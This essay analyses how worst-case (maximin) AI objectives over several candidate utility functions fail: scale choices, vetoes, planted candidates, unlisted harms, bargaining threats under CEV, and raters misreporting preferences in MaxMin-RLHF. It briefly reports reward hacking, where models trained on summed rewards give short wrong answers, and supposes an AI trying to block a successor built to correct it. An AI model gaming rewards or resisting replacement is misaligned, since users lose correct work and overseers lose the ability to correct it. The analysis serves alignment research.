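# How worst-case objective targets can be manipulated or satisfied by bad outcomes

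## The worst-case target and three ways it can fail

A worst-case target gives an AI system something to aim for when its designers can't settle on a single goal. They give the system a list of candidate goals, and it acts so that the least satisfied goal is satisfied as well as possible. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. Hubin, in *Minimizing Maximin*, places it among the strategies for decision under ignorance, where someone must choose without any probabilities to go on. The rule selects the act whose worst possible outcome is better than that of every other act. The philosopher John Rawls argued for it in one special case, where people choose principles for their society without knowing which position in it they will hold.

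In AI work, the unknown is often the goal itself. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the current form of the problem, in which the true reward function, used to score the system's behaviour, lies somewhere in a known set. The system looks for behaviour that does well under whichever function in the set scores it lowest. This is cautious, but because only the lowest score counts, whoever controls that score has a lot of power over the result, and anything missing from the set is ignored.

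### The rule

Each candidate is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. What the AI chooses is a policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines a policy as a map from everything observed so far to the next action, possibly a random one. Since chance affects what happens next, a policy earns an expected score from each candidate: the average over outcomes, weighted by probability. Write $V$ for the list and $\mathbb{E}[v \mid \pi]$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ under candidate $v$. The worst-case target is then

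$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{v \in V}\ \mathbb{E}[v \mid \pi]$$

The worst-case target rates each policy by its lowest expected score across the candidate reward functions, then selects the policy with the highest such score. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward function that gives that policy the lowest expected score, from among those consistent with what the agent knows. In the paper's example, a robot has two routes. The top route earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under the other, and the bottom route earns 90 under both. The robot takes the bottom route because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

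Here is a slightly bigger toy case, with two candidates and four options.

| Option | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin picks $x_3$, the compromise. (A fair coin toss between $x_1$ and $x_2$ would tie with it, since each candidate then expects 3. Suppose for simplicity that the AI has to pick one option outright.)

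### Why anyone would want it

Adding scores up lets a gain on one candidate offset a loss on another, and this happens in practice. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on the sum of two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. They asked for the remainder when 46<sup>925</sup> is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens (word fragments). After training on the sum, it wrote "1" and stopped after 8 tokens. Across their runs, the total reward kept rising while correctness collapsed. A minimum would not reward this behavior, because a short wrong answer scores zero on correctness and therefore zero overall. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, criticize averages for the same reason, since strong correctness can hide a critical failure on safety. They propose a soft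 minimum, a smooth average that gives most of its weight to the lowest scores.

The other attraction is that the rule needs no probabilities over the candidates. A weighted average needs weights, and designers who are torn between moral theories may have no honest way to choose them. Huang and colleagues deliberately assume no distribution over rewards. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, read the entries in the list either as rival moral systems, any of which might be correct, or as the preferences of different people. Protecting the lowest score is insurance against a result that one of the moral systems would judge very bad, or a kind of fairness if the entries are people's preferences.

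A worst-case target tends to make an agent too cautious. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the maximin policy as the one with the highest "security level" and notes that such policies tend to be conservative. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues used worst-case planning to keep a simulated robot off lava that its designer had forgotten to penalise. This worked, but they concede that the same caution would also keep the robot away from unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

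### Zero points and units

Comparing a score of 3 with a score of 5 is meaningless if the two are on different scales. With a single reward function, this problem doesn't arise, because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, as Grand-Clément points out. With a minimum over several functions, making such a change to just one of them can change which option wins. For example, if we add 10 to every score that $v_2$ gives in the table, the lowest scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ become 5, 1 and 3, and $x_1$ wins, even though $v_2$ still ranks the options as before.

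Social choice theorists met this problem when they tried to compare the welfare of different people. Baccelli (2022) observes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that without such comparisons, maximin "could not identify the worst-off". Adding a different constant to each person's welfare scale doesn't change a ranking by total welfare, as long as all the scales share a unit. It can change a ranking by the minimum, because that ranking depends on comparing people's levels of welfare directly.

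The status quo baseline sets the zero point by rescaling every candidate so that doing nothing scores 0. The score then shows whether an outcome is better (positive) or worse (negative) than the result of the AI's inaction. Smith and colleagues use this baseline, as did a 2015 proposal for a low-impact AI.

A different reference point can change the robot's choice. In Huang and colleagues' example, suppose the robot measures each route against an expert who takes the top one. The top route then scores 0 under both reward functions, while the bottom route scores −10 under one and +20 under the other. Because the bottom route's worst case is now −10, the robot switches to the top. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the general pattern for two actions. If one action scores zero under every candidate reward function, the robot chooses it unless the other scores higher under all of them.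 They tried three reference points (the robot's initial state, its typical behaviour in training, and a measure of what all available trajectories offer). Typical training behaviour did best in an informal comparison, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

A shared zero doesn't fix the units. If we multiply all of $v_2$'s original scores by 10, doing nothing stays at 0, but $x_1$ now has a lowest score of 5 against 3 for $x_3$, and it wins again. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, fix both the zero and the units by requiring every candidate to have the same mean and the same standard deviation under a reference policy. This assumes that ordinary behaviour puts equally much at stake under every candidate, and someone who thinks one value matters more than another could fairly object. Eckersley,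 in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that every such scheme for combining objectives, including the soft minimum, contains an exchange-rate problem.

### The guarantee

Suppose one candidate on the list, call it $v^*$, is the true utility function: it measures everything that people actually care about. Nobody needs to know which one it is. Let $\pi_m$ be the maximin policy. Then

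$$\mathbb{E}[v^* \mid \pi_m]\ \geq\ \min_{v \in V} \mathbb{E}[v \mid \pi_m]$$

because no member of a list scores below the list's minimum. The right-hand side is the maximin value, 3 in the table. With the status quo baseline the value can't drop below 0, since the AI always has the option of doing nothing. So if the truth is on the list, the AI expects to leave people no worse off than inaction would. This is a promise about expected scores, so it also relies on the AI predicting the consequences of its policies correctly.

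The same argument works with other baselines. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states it for a system that learns from an expert. If the true cost function is in a set, and the system does no worse than the expert on the worst cost function in that set, then it does no worse than the expert on the true one.

Liu and colleagues prove a more quantitative version. Their system has a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is really valued, and its candidates are all the reward functions that have correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. With the proxy scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the candidates on that same scale, the true gain over the reference policy is at least

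$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference. A weak correlation puts a large penalty on departures, and copying the reference exactly gives a bound of 0. The theorem requires that the true reward belong to the set and that the new policy only take actions that the reference policy has some chance of taking in the same situation.

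Requiring the true reward to be among the possibilities is demanding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their own method can't be expected to do well unless the true reward, or something reasonably close, is among them. They note that if their simulation had described terrain by its colour values, probably no reward function in the space they searched would have captured the true one.

### Changing the list

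We now add a third candidate, $v_3$, which scores $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and doing nothing at −1, 2, −1 and 0. In a separate case, we instead add $-v_1$, the negative of the first candidate, to the original two. The lowest scores are as follows.

| Option | $v_1, v_2$ | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | $v_1, v_2, -v_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $x_3$ | **3** | −1 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** |
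| Winner | $x_3$ | $x_2$ | Do nothing |

With $v_3$ on the list, $x_2$ wins. The compromise loses because its score under $v_3$ is slightly negative, at −1. The change lowers the score under $v_1$ from 3 to 1 and raises the score under $v_2$ from 3 to 5, so anyone who favours $v_2$ has a motive to get something like $v_3$ onto the list. Letting the AI randomise would reduce this problem but not remove it. Its best lottery would choose $x_2$ with probability 6/7 and $x_1$ with probability 1/7, for a lowest expected score of 11/7.

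Adding $-v_1$ is cruder. Every option that raises $v_1$ lowers $-v_1$ by the same amount, so all three active options fall below zero and the AI does nothing. Randomising can't help. This is a veto, meaning that one candidate can make an option lose however well the option scores on all the others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a related result about regret, the shortfall from the best attainable score. No policy can optimise both a generic reward function and its inverse, so if the set of reward functions is rich enough, no policy does well in the worst case. Paralysis doesn't require exact opposites, either. Smith and colleagues expect that with dozens of objectives under a strict maximin, "no action" would win most of the time, because almost any action scores badly on at least one of them.

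The final failure keeps the original two candidates but adds an option, $x_4$, which scores 4 on both and also destroys something that neither measures. Its lowest score is 4, which beats $x_3$ and is the best result so far by the AI's measure. But if the true utility function puts $x_4$ at −20, the guarantee doesn't cover that loss, because the true function was never among the candidates. The baseline doesn't prevent it either, since it only rules out losses that lower some candidate's score.

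Adding candidates to the list may fix the problem with $x_4$, because one of them may measure what the current list misses. But each addition either lowers the maximin value or leaves it unchanged, and each is another possible veto.

### Who causes the failure

The entry $-v_1$ may come from a legitimate participant who sincerely wants the opposite of what $v_1$ measures, or who exaggerated a milder preference to get more influence. The guarantee still holds, but the guaranteed level is now only what the AI would deliver by staying idle. This case violates the assumption that the entries are honestly reported on a common scale and leave some worthwhile option that everyone can accept.

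An outside adversary can produce exactly the same column of numbers. But the adversary has no claim to be on the list, so the broken assumption is about where the entries came from. A planted candidate is one that an adversary has supplied or altered, directly or through the data behind it, to change the result. Supplying an extra candidate lowers the floor but leaves the guarantee formally true. Altering an existing one can be worse, because if the adversary overwrites the true utility function, the list no longer contains it and the guarantee no longer holds.

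With $x_4$, everyone reports honestly and nobody tampers with anything, but the optimizer finds an option that scores well on the list and ruins an unlisted concern, something people value that no candidate measures. The assumption that the true utility function is on the list is false here. Harder optimization makes this more worrying. Liu and colleagues observe that a proxy can agree with the true reward in situations the reference policy reaches and diverge from it without limit elsewhere, and a system under strong pressure to score well may exploit those other situations.

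Evidence about these failures comes from thought experiments, proofs, arguments from models and training experiments. A thought experiment, like the table above, shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. A proof covers every system that meets its premises, so the open question is whether real systems meet them. An argument from a model depends on whether the model keeps the features that matter. Only training experiments provide measured failure rates, and those rates apply to the particular systems tested, under attacks and scoring errors that the researchers chose.

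## Thought experiments in which one entry blocks or steers the outcome

A single entry can stop an AI with a worst-case target from acting, as the 2015 proposal for a low-impact AI acknowledges. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes the general aim of such work as a powerful AI that won't change the world extensively, even if its designers give it a dangerous goal. The 2015 proposal limits harm instead of the size of the change. It lists every utility function that might be right and uses immediate shutdown as the status quo baseline, so the AI acts only if no candidate's expected score falls below 0. The AI could still transform the world if the expected result scored better than shutdown on every candidate.

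The expected scores all assume that the AI has observations that identify which universe it is in. Suppose it lacks them and considers two universes equally likely. In ours, its plan gives $v_1$ a gain of 10 and $v_2$ a loss of 4, and in the other it does the reverse. Each candidate averages +3, so the plan looks safe to the AI, but anyone in our universe who cares about $v_2$ loses 4. The proposal's author found this worrying because designers can't write down everything they know. The baseline is also hard to compute, because the AI has to estimate what would happen after a shutdown, including the chance that people later build a friendly AI.

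### A candidate and its opposite

The admission concerns lists that contain both $v$ and $-v$. Take any policy $\pi$ and let $s = \mathbb{E}[v \mid \pi]$. Then

$$\min_{u \in V}\ \mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi]\ \leq\ \min(s, -s)\ =\ -|s|\ \leq\ 0$$

Doing nothing scores 0 on every candidate, so no policy beats it, and a policy can tie with it only if $s = 0$.

There is a narrow exception. An option that scores exactly 0 on $v$ and 5 on everything else ties with doing nothing, and the designers could add a tie-break in favour of acting. But almost any action will raise or lower $v$ slightly. An AI that can randomise can also reach an average of 0 by tossing a coin between an option that scores +8 on $v$ and one that scores −8, but this doesn't seem cautious, since either result has a large effect on $v$.

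An opposed pair is a special case of this deadlock. If some weighted average of the candidates is zero or less for every policy, the minimum can't be positive, because a minimum never exceeds an average. Suppose three people share a fixed sum of money and the AI can only redistribute it. No two of them want opposite things, but their gains and losses always add up to zero, so any change leaves someone worse off.

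One version of the proposal can avoid this deadlock when the entries are candidates and the AI can still learn which one is right. This version scores each candidate on what would happen if that candidate were true. Suppose option A scores +5 on $v$ and option B scores −5, and the AI will see a clue that points to the right candidate 75% of the time. It chooses A if the clue favours $v$ and B if the clue favours $-v$. Its expected score is then $0.75 \times 5 - 0.25 \times 5 = 2.5$, whichever candidate is true.

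This works for rival guesses about a single truth, but not if $v$ and $-v$ are the wishes of two different people, since both are then true and no clue can rule either out. The author also noticed a conflict with the safety measure above, because an AI that already takes a great deal of information for granted may learn nothing new from later observations about which candidate is right.

Another variant gives a small weight $\epsilon > 0$ to some favoured goal $u$, so the AI maximises $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[u] + \min_v \mathbb{E}[v]$. If $u$ also scores 0 at shutdown, no candidate can lose more than $\epsilon$ times the gain in $u$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a gain of 200, the loss is at most 2. The AI can therefore act despite the opposed pair, but may breach the guarantee by a small, bounded amount. The author meant this for an AI that should accept being switched off, but warned that if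 the AI learns $u$ was wrong after lowering some candidates' scores, it might next raise them again instead of shutting down.

### Wrong entries and stubborn ones

Readers of the proposal raised two further worries. Suppose one candidate value is a mistake, and the AI predicts that people will notice and build a successor without it. The AI might then try to stop them from building the successor, or try to get the mistaken value included in it.

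The author replied that the status quo already includes people designing that successor. Blocking it would satisfy the successor's values less than a shutdown would, so the attempt would get a negative score and rank below doing nothing. This is a decent reply, but it holds only if the successor's utility function is on the list. A likely reason to build a new AI is that people have discovered values missing from their earlier list, and the reply doesn't cover those values.

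The other worry was that a candidate scoring far below the rest would keep them from influencing the outcome. A shared zero point stops anyone from causing this by subtracting a constant from a candidate's scores. But the author conceded that one candidate might be much harder to raise above 0 than the others, and the AI would then spend more of its resources on it. Suppose the AI has one unit of effort to divide, and each unit adds 10 points to $v_1$ but only 1 point to $v_2$. Maximin equalises the two scores by spending 10/11 of the effort on $v_2$. Both end up at about 0.91, though $v_1$ could have reached 10 if it had received all the effort.

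One reader wondered whether a soft minimum would help. Another suggested a rule that starts out close to an average and approaches maximin as the AI gains resources. A standard soft minimum of scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta s_i}\right)$$

where a large $\beta$ makes it behave like a strict minimum and a small $\beta$ makes it behave like a mean, so the second suggestion amounts to letting $\beta$ grow. With $\beta = 1$, the AI in the effort example gives $v_1$ about 30% of its effort. The scores become 3.0 and 0.70, so the stubborn candidate gives up 0.21 and the other gains about 2.1.

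The soft minimum can also break the deadlock. In the earlier list of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $-v_1$, the option $x_2$ scores 1, 5 and −1, so a strict minimum rejects it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the soft minimum of these scores is about +0.5, so the AI picks $x_2$ over doing nothing. If $\beta$ is above roughly 0.96, the AI does nothing.

The soft minimum allows some candidates to lose, but for any option the AI prefers to inaction, it caps each candidate's loss at $\ln(n)/\beta$, where $n$ is the number of candidates. At $\beta = 0.5$, the cap is about 2.2 points for three candidates and about 46 points for a list of 8 billion people. A 46-point loss could be trivial or catastrophic depending on the units, so the soft minimum weakens the veto by relying more heavily on scales that nobody knows how to set.

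### When the list is everyone

Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that some rules for powerful AI permit nothing at all. One example is a rule that allows only Pareto improvements, meaning changes that help someone and leave nobody worse off. In a large group of humans, he says, anything a powerful AI could do would make things worse for someone, and so would doing nothing. The rule therefore permits neither action nor inaction, so it isn't even a coherent proposal.

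He asserts the premise more than he defends it, but it's plausible at this scale. If each of 8 billion people had the same independent chance of losing from some policy, that chance would have to be about one in 11.5 billion or lower to give at least even odds that nobody lost. Real chances aren't independent, and an AI looking for harmless policies could compensate the people it would otherwise hurt. But compensation wouldn't work if even one person objected to other people's gains as such and wanted nothing else.

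Only part of Cederborg's argument carries over to maximin. His charge of incoherence doesn't apply, because the status quo baseline scores inaction at 0 for everyone by definition, so maximin always has at least one acceptable policy. But if he is right that every action hurts someone, then every action has a negative minimum and doing nothing is the unique best choice. The AI would then let a patient die of a disease it could have cured, and the baseline wouldn't count the death as a loss.

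Lists of moral theories are less exposed to this problem. Cederborg acknowledges that a person torn between several theories would be surprised to find that one of them wanted to hurt another, whereas a large group of people is certain to contain that kind of hostility. The 2015 proposal concerned designers who were unsure which utility function was right, so his objection applies most strongly if someone reuses the rule to combine the wishes of a whole population.

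### A baseline that rewards threats

Cederborg's other main case concerns a bargaining rule instead of maximin, but it shows how much damage a badly chosen baseline can do. Its background is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal for an extremely advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented CEV, describes it in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* roughly as doing what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and knew themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree.

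A parliamentary version gives each person a delegate for questions on which people wouldn't agree. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a random draw would settle the vote, so each has some chance of getting their way entirely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised this parliament for a single person weighing moral theories, and Yudkowsky later proposed using it for humanity.

The imaginary lottery has the sensible purpose of protecting minorities. Under plain majority rule, as Cederborg explains, a united 51% who thought it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% could have a powerful AI do it. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea, because persecution can start a civil war. The AI removes that risk, but the lottery gives the majority another reason not to ignore the minority, whose vote might be drawn.

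The lottery gives the most bargaining power to those whose victory would be worst. Cederborg imagines Bill, who believes that every other human deserves to suffer. The other delegates have to treat Bill's vote as a real danger, and they can only get him to change it by offering him something, so they will offer more if he wants to do greater harm.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the argument and put numbers on it. Suppose 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. Score Heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and Hell at −100. If there is no deal, an ordinary person faces

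$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

That is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would accept a deal in which the 1% hurt no one but take all the resources or, in Yudkowsky's words, "steal the entire future".

More generally, if a fraction $q$ wants Hell and Hell is $h$ times as bad as Heaven is good, the no-deal value for everyone else is $(1-q) - qh$. This falls below zero once $q$ exceeds $1/(1+h)$.

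The arithmetic shows what ordinary people would accept, but they might hold out for better terms. The Nash bargaining solution, a common model of negotiated compromise, picks the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over no deal. Suppose the 1% value harmless control of all the resources as highly as they value Hell, and get nothing from other people's Heaven. Suppose everyone else's score falls in proportion to the resources they give up. These assumptions give the following results.

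| How bad Hell is ($h$) | No-deal value for the 99% | Share of people needed to push it below 0 | Resources the 1% get under Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | 0.01% | 100% |

On Yudkowsky's numbers, then, the majority might give up very little in a compromise. But Cederborg's main point still holds, because the majority gives up more as the harm grows, and for bad enough harms the 1% get everything even under this gentler rule. An AI able to invent torments might well push $h$ very high.

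If the same people are on a worst-case list with inaction at 0, Hell never wins, however much the 1% want it, because it scores terribly for everyone else. The size of $h$ makes no difference, so the 1% gain nothing by threatening harm. They still do well, because the minimum doesn't depend on how many people are in each group. If they care only about resources, the AI equalises the two groups' scores by giving them half, and it would do the same for one person facing 8 billion. If they also lose a point from other people living in full Heaven, and proportionally less from a smaller Heaven, they get two thirds. If they resent other people's Heaven and no amount of resources can make up for it, their candidate is $-v$ and the AI shuts down.

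### Replies to the bargaining case

The simplest reply is to leave such people out. Few would object, but once designers start excluding people, it becomes harder to get everybody to agree on the target, and groups may fight over who counts. Excluding the worst offenders also leaves the incentive in place because, as Cederborg describes it, the advantage goes to whichever group wants the most serious harm, and any remaining population will include such a group.

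He would rather give each person meaningful influence over which preferences *about them* the AI adopts. For example, the AI could ignore Bill's wishes concerning Steve unless they express concern for Steve's welfare or Steve approves of them. Hell would then no longer be an option in the bargaining, and Bill would still have a vote on other matters. It is less clear what to do about a wish that mentions nobody in particular, such as a conviction that no AI should tolerate heresy.

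Another reply is to change the baseline, and Yudkowsky agrees that this problem is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. But the obvious replacements also have problems. Dropping the lottery would again let 51% of people do as they please. If Cederborg's premise is right, keeping the lottery but allowing only Pareto improvements permits nothing.

An older idea is to put a floor under the delegates' scores, so that any outcome worse than no deal counts as equal to no deal. With Yudkowsky's numbers, Hell would then count as −0.01 instead of −100. The lottery would be worth about 0.99 to ordinary people, and they would refuse to give up more than about 1% of Heaven. The floor removes the threat, but it also removes the delegates' reason to avoid Hell, which they would now score as a very mild disappointment. Relying on the floor would be reckless unless something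 else ruled Hell out.

Other critics doubt that such preferences would survive reflection. CEV works from what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, and people who now favour eternal torment may be confused. If that's true of all of them, $q$ is zero and the problem disappears. Cederborg's scenario assumes that the wish is a settled moral conviction, which new facts might not change. Nobody has extrapolated a person's values in this way, so there is little evidence for either view.

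The right value of $h$ is also uncertain. Evolved creatures may be able to suffer far more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, but in future minds the two capacities might be closer to equal. At $h = 1$, the 1% get about 1% of the resources, which seems reasonably fair.

In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, one reader doubts that anyone would build such an AI, since developers would rather align it with their own goals than with everyone's. Cederborg hopes this is right but doesn't think it safe to assume. An AI that follows instructions might come first, and its owners could still use it to build something like CEV later.

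### Sincere and feigned extremes

Yudkowsky specifies that the people in his note actually want Hell and aren't demanding it as a negotiating tactic. But people can also exaggerate their demands as a tactic. For example, someone whose ideal amount of some good is 6 could instruct their delegate to demand 12, then "concede" 6 in return for favours on another issue.

Exaggeration works on a worst-case target as well. In the original two-candidate table, the person behind $v_2$ can get $x_2$ chosen without adding a third candidate, by reporting scores of −1, 5 and −1 for the three active options instead of the true 1, 5 and 3. (There are theorems about when a rule can prevent this sort of misreporting.)

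Sincere and feigned extreme preferences call for different remedies. A perfect lie detector would expose someone who exaggerates, but it would not help with Bill, whose delegate in Cederborg's scenario already represents him with complete accuracy. A feigned preference may also become sincere. If the AI reads preferences directly from people's brains, a determined strategist could try to change what they really want before the reading, and if that worked, the lie detector would not expose them.

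All these cases assume that the list includes the extreme entry. Yudkowsky's 1% is an illustration and isn't based on a survey. To estimate the real danger of the parliamentary scheme, we'd need to know how many people would want to harm others after reflection, and how bad that harm would be on a scale that everyone shares.

The deadlock requires much less, since a single entry can cause it, however weakly its holder feels. If one person in a billion had an objection to everyone else's good fortune that nothing could appease, a list of 8 billion people would contain about eight of them. Designers who write down six moral theories can check each one for such an objection.

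## Proofs about people who misreport their preferences

Three people live at positions 0, 4 and 10 on a long street, and each wants a new library as close to home as possible. If each person's score is minus the distance they have to walk, a worst-case target puts the library at 5, halfway between the two outermost homes, and nobody walks further than 5. If the person at 10 claims to live at 20, the midpoint moves to 10. The library is then built right where that person lives, and the person at 0 has to walk 10.

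The scales aren't to blame. Everyone measures distance in the same units from the same zero, and the lie works anyway.

The median home, at 4, is a safer choice. The person at 10 can't pull it closer, because any claim above 4 leaves the median where it is and any claim below 4 moves it further away. The person at 0 can't pull it closer either, for the same reason, and the person at 4 already has no distance to walk. The median rule is strategyproof, which means that nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. But the person at 10 has to walk 6 under this rule, compared with 5 under the midpoint rule if everyone reports honestly.

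*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses an older idea that explains the difference between the midpoint and median rules. If everyone else's reports stay fixed, the outcomes that one person could bring about by changing their own report form that person's menu. A strategyproof rule always gives an honest person their favourite outcome from their menu. Under the midpoint rule, the person at 10 could put the library anywhere on the street, but an honest report puts it at 5. Under the median rule, their menu runs only from 0 to 4, and an honest report puts the library at 4, the closest available point to 10.

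### How much the worst-off person loses

In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) evaluate strategyproof rules for this problem by dividing the longest walk under the rule by the longest walk under the best possible site. Without randomness, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.

The proof is short. Suppose some rule did guarantee less than 2. Put two people at 0 and 1, and say the rule builds at 0.6. Now suppose the second person really lives at 0.6. The best site is 0.3, so to keep the longest walk below twice the optimum, the rule has to build strictly between 0 and 0.6. But the second person can claim to live at 1, which makes the rule build at 0.6, right where they live. So the rule isn't strategyproof after all. (The same argument works for any other site, after swapping the two people if necessary.)

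Simple rules such as always building at the leftmost home or at the median home achieve a ratio of 2. Both are also group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can lie in a way that benefits all its members.

Randomness lowers the ratio to 3/2. The rule builds at the leftmost home with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4 and at the midpoint with probability 1/2. In the example, an honest person at 10 expects to walk

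$$\tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 5 = 5$$

If they claim to live at 20, the possible sites become 0, 20 and 10, and they expect to walk $\tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 5$. The closer midpoint exactly offsets the risk of a library at 20. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof rule, even a randomised one, can guarantee a ratio below 3/2. These limits seem fairly robust, since *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) finds the same factor of 2, and a lower bound of about 1.5 for randomised rules, when one facility already exists.

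Charging each person for how far their report moves the site can remove the loss altogether. Without the person at 10, the library would go at 2. If they report honestly, it moves to 5, so they walk 5 and pay 3. If they claim to be at 20, it moves to 10, so they walk 0 and pay 8. The total is 8 either way, so lying gains them nothing. But charging people for a say in how an AI behaves would be hard to defend, and it would favour those who can easily afford the fee.

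### A language model trained for its worst-off raters

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices mostly learns what the majority likes. In one test with simulated raters, where one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the reward model predicted about 72% of the majority's choices and did worse than guessing on the minority's, at 42%.

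Their alternative is a worst-case target taken over groups of raters. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. After that, each round of training finds the group with the lowest expected score and adjusts the language model towards that group's preferences, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

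The method worked well when raters were honest. In a simulation with 60 raters in two equal groups, it had sorted all of them correctly by the fourth iteration. The trained model beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's preferences and 60% judged by the other's. A model trained on a single reward model from ten-to-one data beat the original in 55% and 45%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rater can gain under this method by lying about their preferences. Its example has two raters and two answers, $a$ and $b$, each with two features, say, detail and humour. A rater scores an answer by multiplying each feature by their weight for it and adding the results. Answer $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer $b$ has (3/4, 0). Rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), while rater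 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2).

| | Answer $a$ | Answer $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true weights (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lowest score if both are honest | **1/2** | 3/8 |
| Rater 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lowest score if rater 1 lies | 0 | **3/8** |

If both raters are honest, the method picks $a$. If rater 1 pretends to hate humour, it picks $b$, which raises rater 1's true score from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers rater 2's from 1/2 to 3/8. To keep the example simple, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the method learns the reported weights exactly and leave out the penalty for differing from the original model.

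They also cover only a fixed choice between the two answers, but randomising doesn't prevent the manipulation. If rater 1 reports the false weights (1, −1), the best lottery picks $b$ with probability 4/7, which still raises rater 1's expected score to about 0.64. Rater 1 can do better by reporting (1/2, −1/2), which scores $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 3/8. Any chance of $a$ then lowers the minimum score, so the best lottery always picks $b$. Rater 1 does best by claiming to like *both* answers less than they really do. A worst-case target maximises the lowest reported score, so a rater who lies has reason to appear worst off.

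The example gives each rater a separate reward function. In the method as Chakraborty and colleagues ran it, a lone liar would have less influence because they would share a reward model with many honest raters. A group that agreed on the same lie would lose less influence this way.

### What strategyproofness costs on average

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove two more alarming results, but both concern average welfare and not the worst-off rater.

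One proof is about a method that maximises the average score. In its example, every rater but one strongly prefers answer $a$. Answer $b$ offers the remaining rater a tiny benefit and has a large amount of some feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care enormously about that feature, this rater gets $b$ chosen, and average welfare falls from nearly its maximum to nearly zero. A worst-case target would score the two answers equally, with or without the lie, because each leaves somebody at 0. So the example doesn't show that one liar can do comparable damage under a worst-case target.

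The other result is a trade-off between strategyproofness and average welfare. With $k$ raters, every strategyproof RLHF method has cases where it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, even with unlimited data.

The proof relies on a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. If voters can rank the options in any order and at least three different options can win, the only strategyproof rules without randomness are dictatorships, which always choose one particular voter's favourite. To apply this to RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues give every answer its own feature, so that raters' weights can express any ranking. Each rater scores their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0.

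Suppose the method is a dictatorship with ten raters, where the dictator's favourite answer is everyone else's last choice and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks the dictator's favourite, which has an average score of 0.1, when the second choice would have scored nearly 1. The only other possibility is a method that always chooses between the same two answers, and it fails when everyone agrees that both are nearly worthless. By a later theorem of Gibbard's, a strategyproof randomised method must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed answers. Such a lottery does badly when the raters all have different favourites but share a second choice.

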